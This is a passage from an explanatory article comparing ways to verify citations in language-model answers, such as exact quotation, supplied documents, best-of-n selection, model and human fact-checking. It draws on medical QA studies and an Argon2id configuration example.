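| Quote the exact passage | A few extra lines for each claim | Conditions outside the quotation |
| Answer only from supplied documents | Someone has to choose and update them; some questions go unanswered | Misreadings, and errors in the documents |
| Write several answers and keep the best-supported one | Several times the computing | Errors that the judge can't detect |
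| Have a model check every claim | At least one judgement for each claim | Errors that the judge shares with the writer |
| Have a person check important claims | From minutes to an hour | Whatever the reviewer overlooks or doesn't understand |

Exact quotation is the easiest of these for the reader to check. A program can confirm that the words are in the source, and a person can go straight to them. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic offers developers a tool that returns the exact position of the cited text in a document. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. For example, a model could quote the RFC's remark about "dedicated brute-force hardware" word for word in support of the 64 MiB setting, although the remark concerns the 2 GiB one.

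Giving the model the documents greatly improved citations in ALCE, but a model can still say things they don't support, as GPT-4 with search did in nearly a third of its medical statements. The method suits a company that wants answers about its own policies or a fixed set of standards. It suits news of recent attacks less well, because somebody would have to keep adding documents.

Choosing the best of four answers raised ChatGPT's citation recall in ALCE by about 11 percentage points. Some of that gain might be artificial, because Gao and colleagues used the same measure to choose the answers and to score them. But human raters also preferred the citations in the chosen answers, so the improvement was at least partly real. The share of expected answers stayed the same.

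Checking every claim with a model can require a lot of computation. An answer with 30 claims and 40 sources needs 1,200 judgements if the program compares every claim with every source, as Wu and colleagues did, but only about 30 if each claim has one marked reference. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits medical answers into single facts, links each to a supplied source and corrects the answer. Small models gained the most from it. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which doctors trusted recommendations much more when they came as single claims with links to guidelines, though that extra trust is justified only if the links are right.

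People are slower at checking answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent 10 to 30 minutes per medical review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers in one dataset, and 15 to 60 minutes in another. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that doctors' satisfaction with an answer did not correlate with the quality of its citations, so an expert's overall impression may reveal little about the sources. The reviewer should instead record a verdict and the supporting passage for each claim.

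A security team can limit the work by having people review only the claims that would change a configuration, a patching decision or a statement to an auditor. For the Argon2id sentence, an engineer would read sections 4 and 7.4 of the RFC, look up the defaults in the installed version of the library, and measure how much memory the login server can spare. If the server can spare 2 GiB for each login, the RFC's first option is available and the default is the wrong setting to cite.
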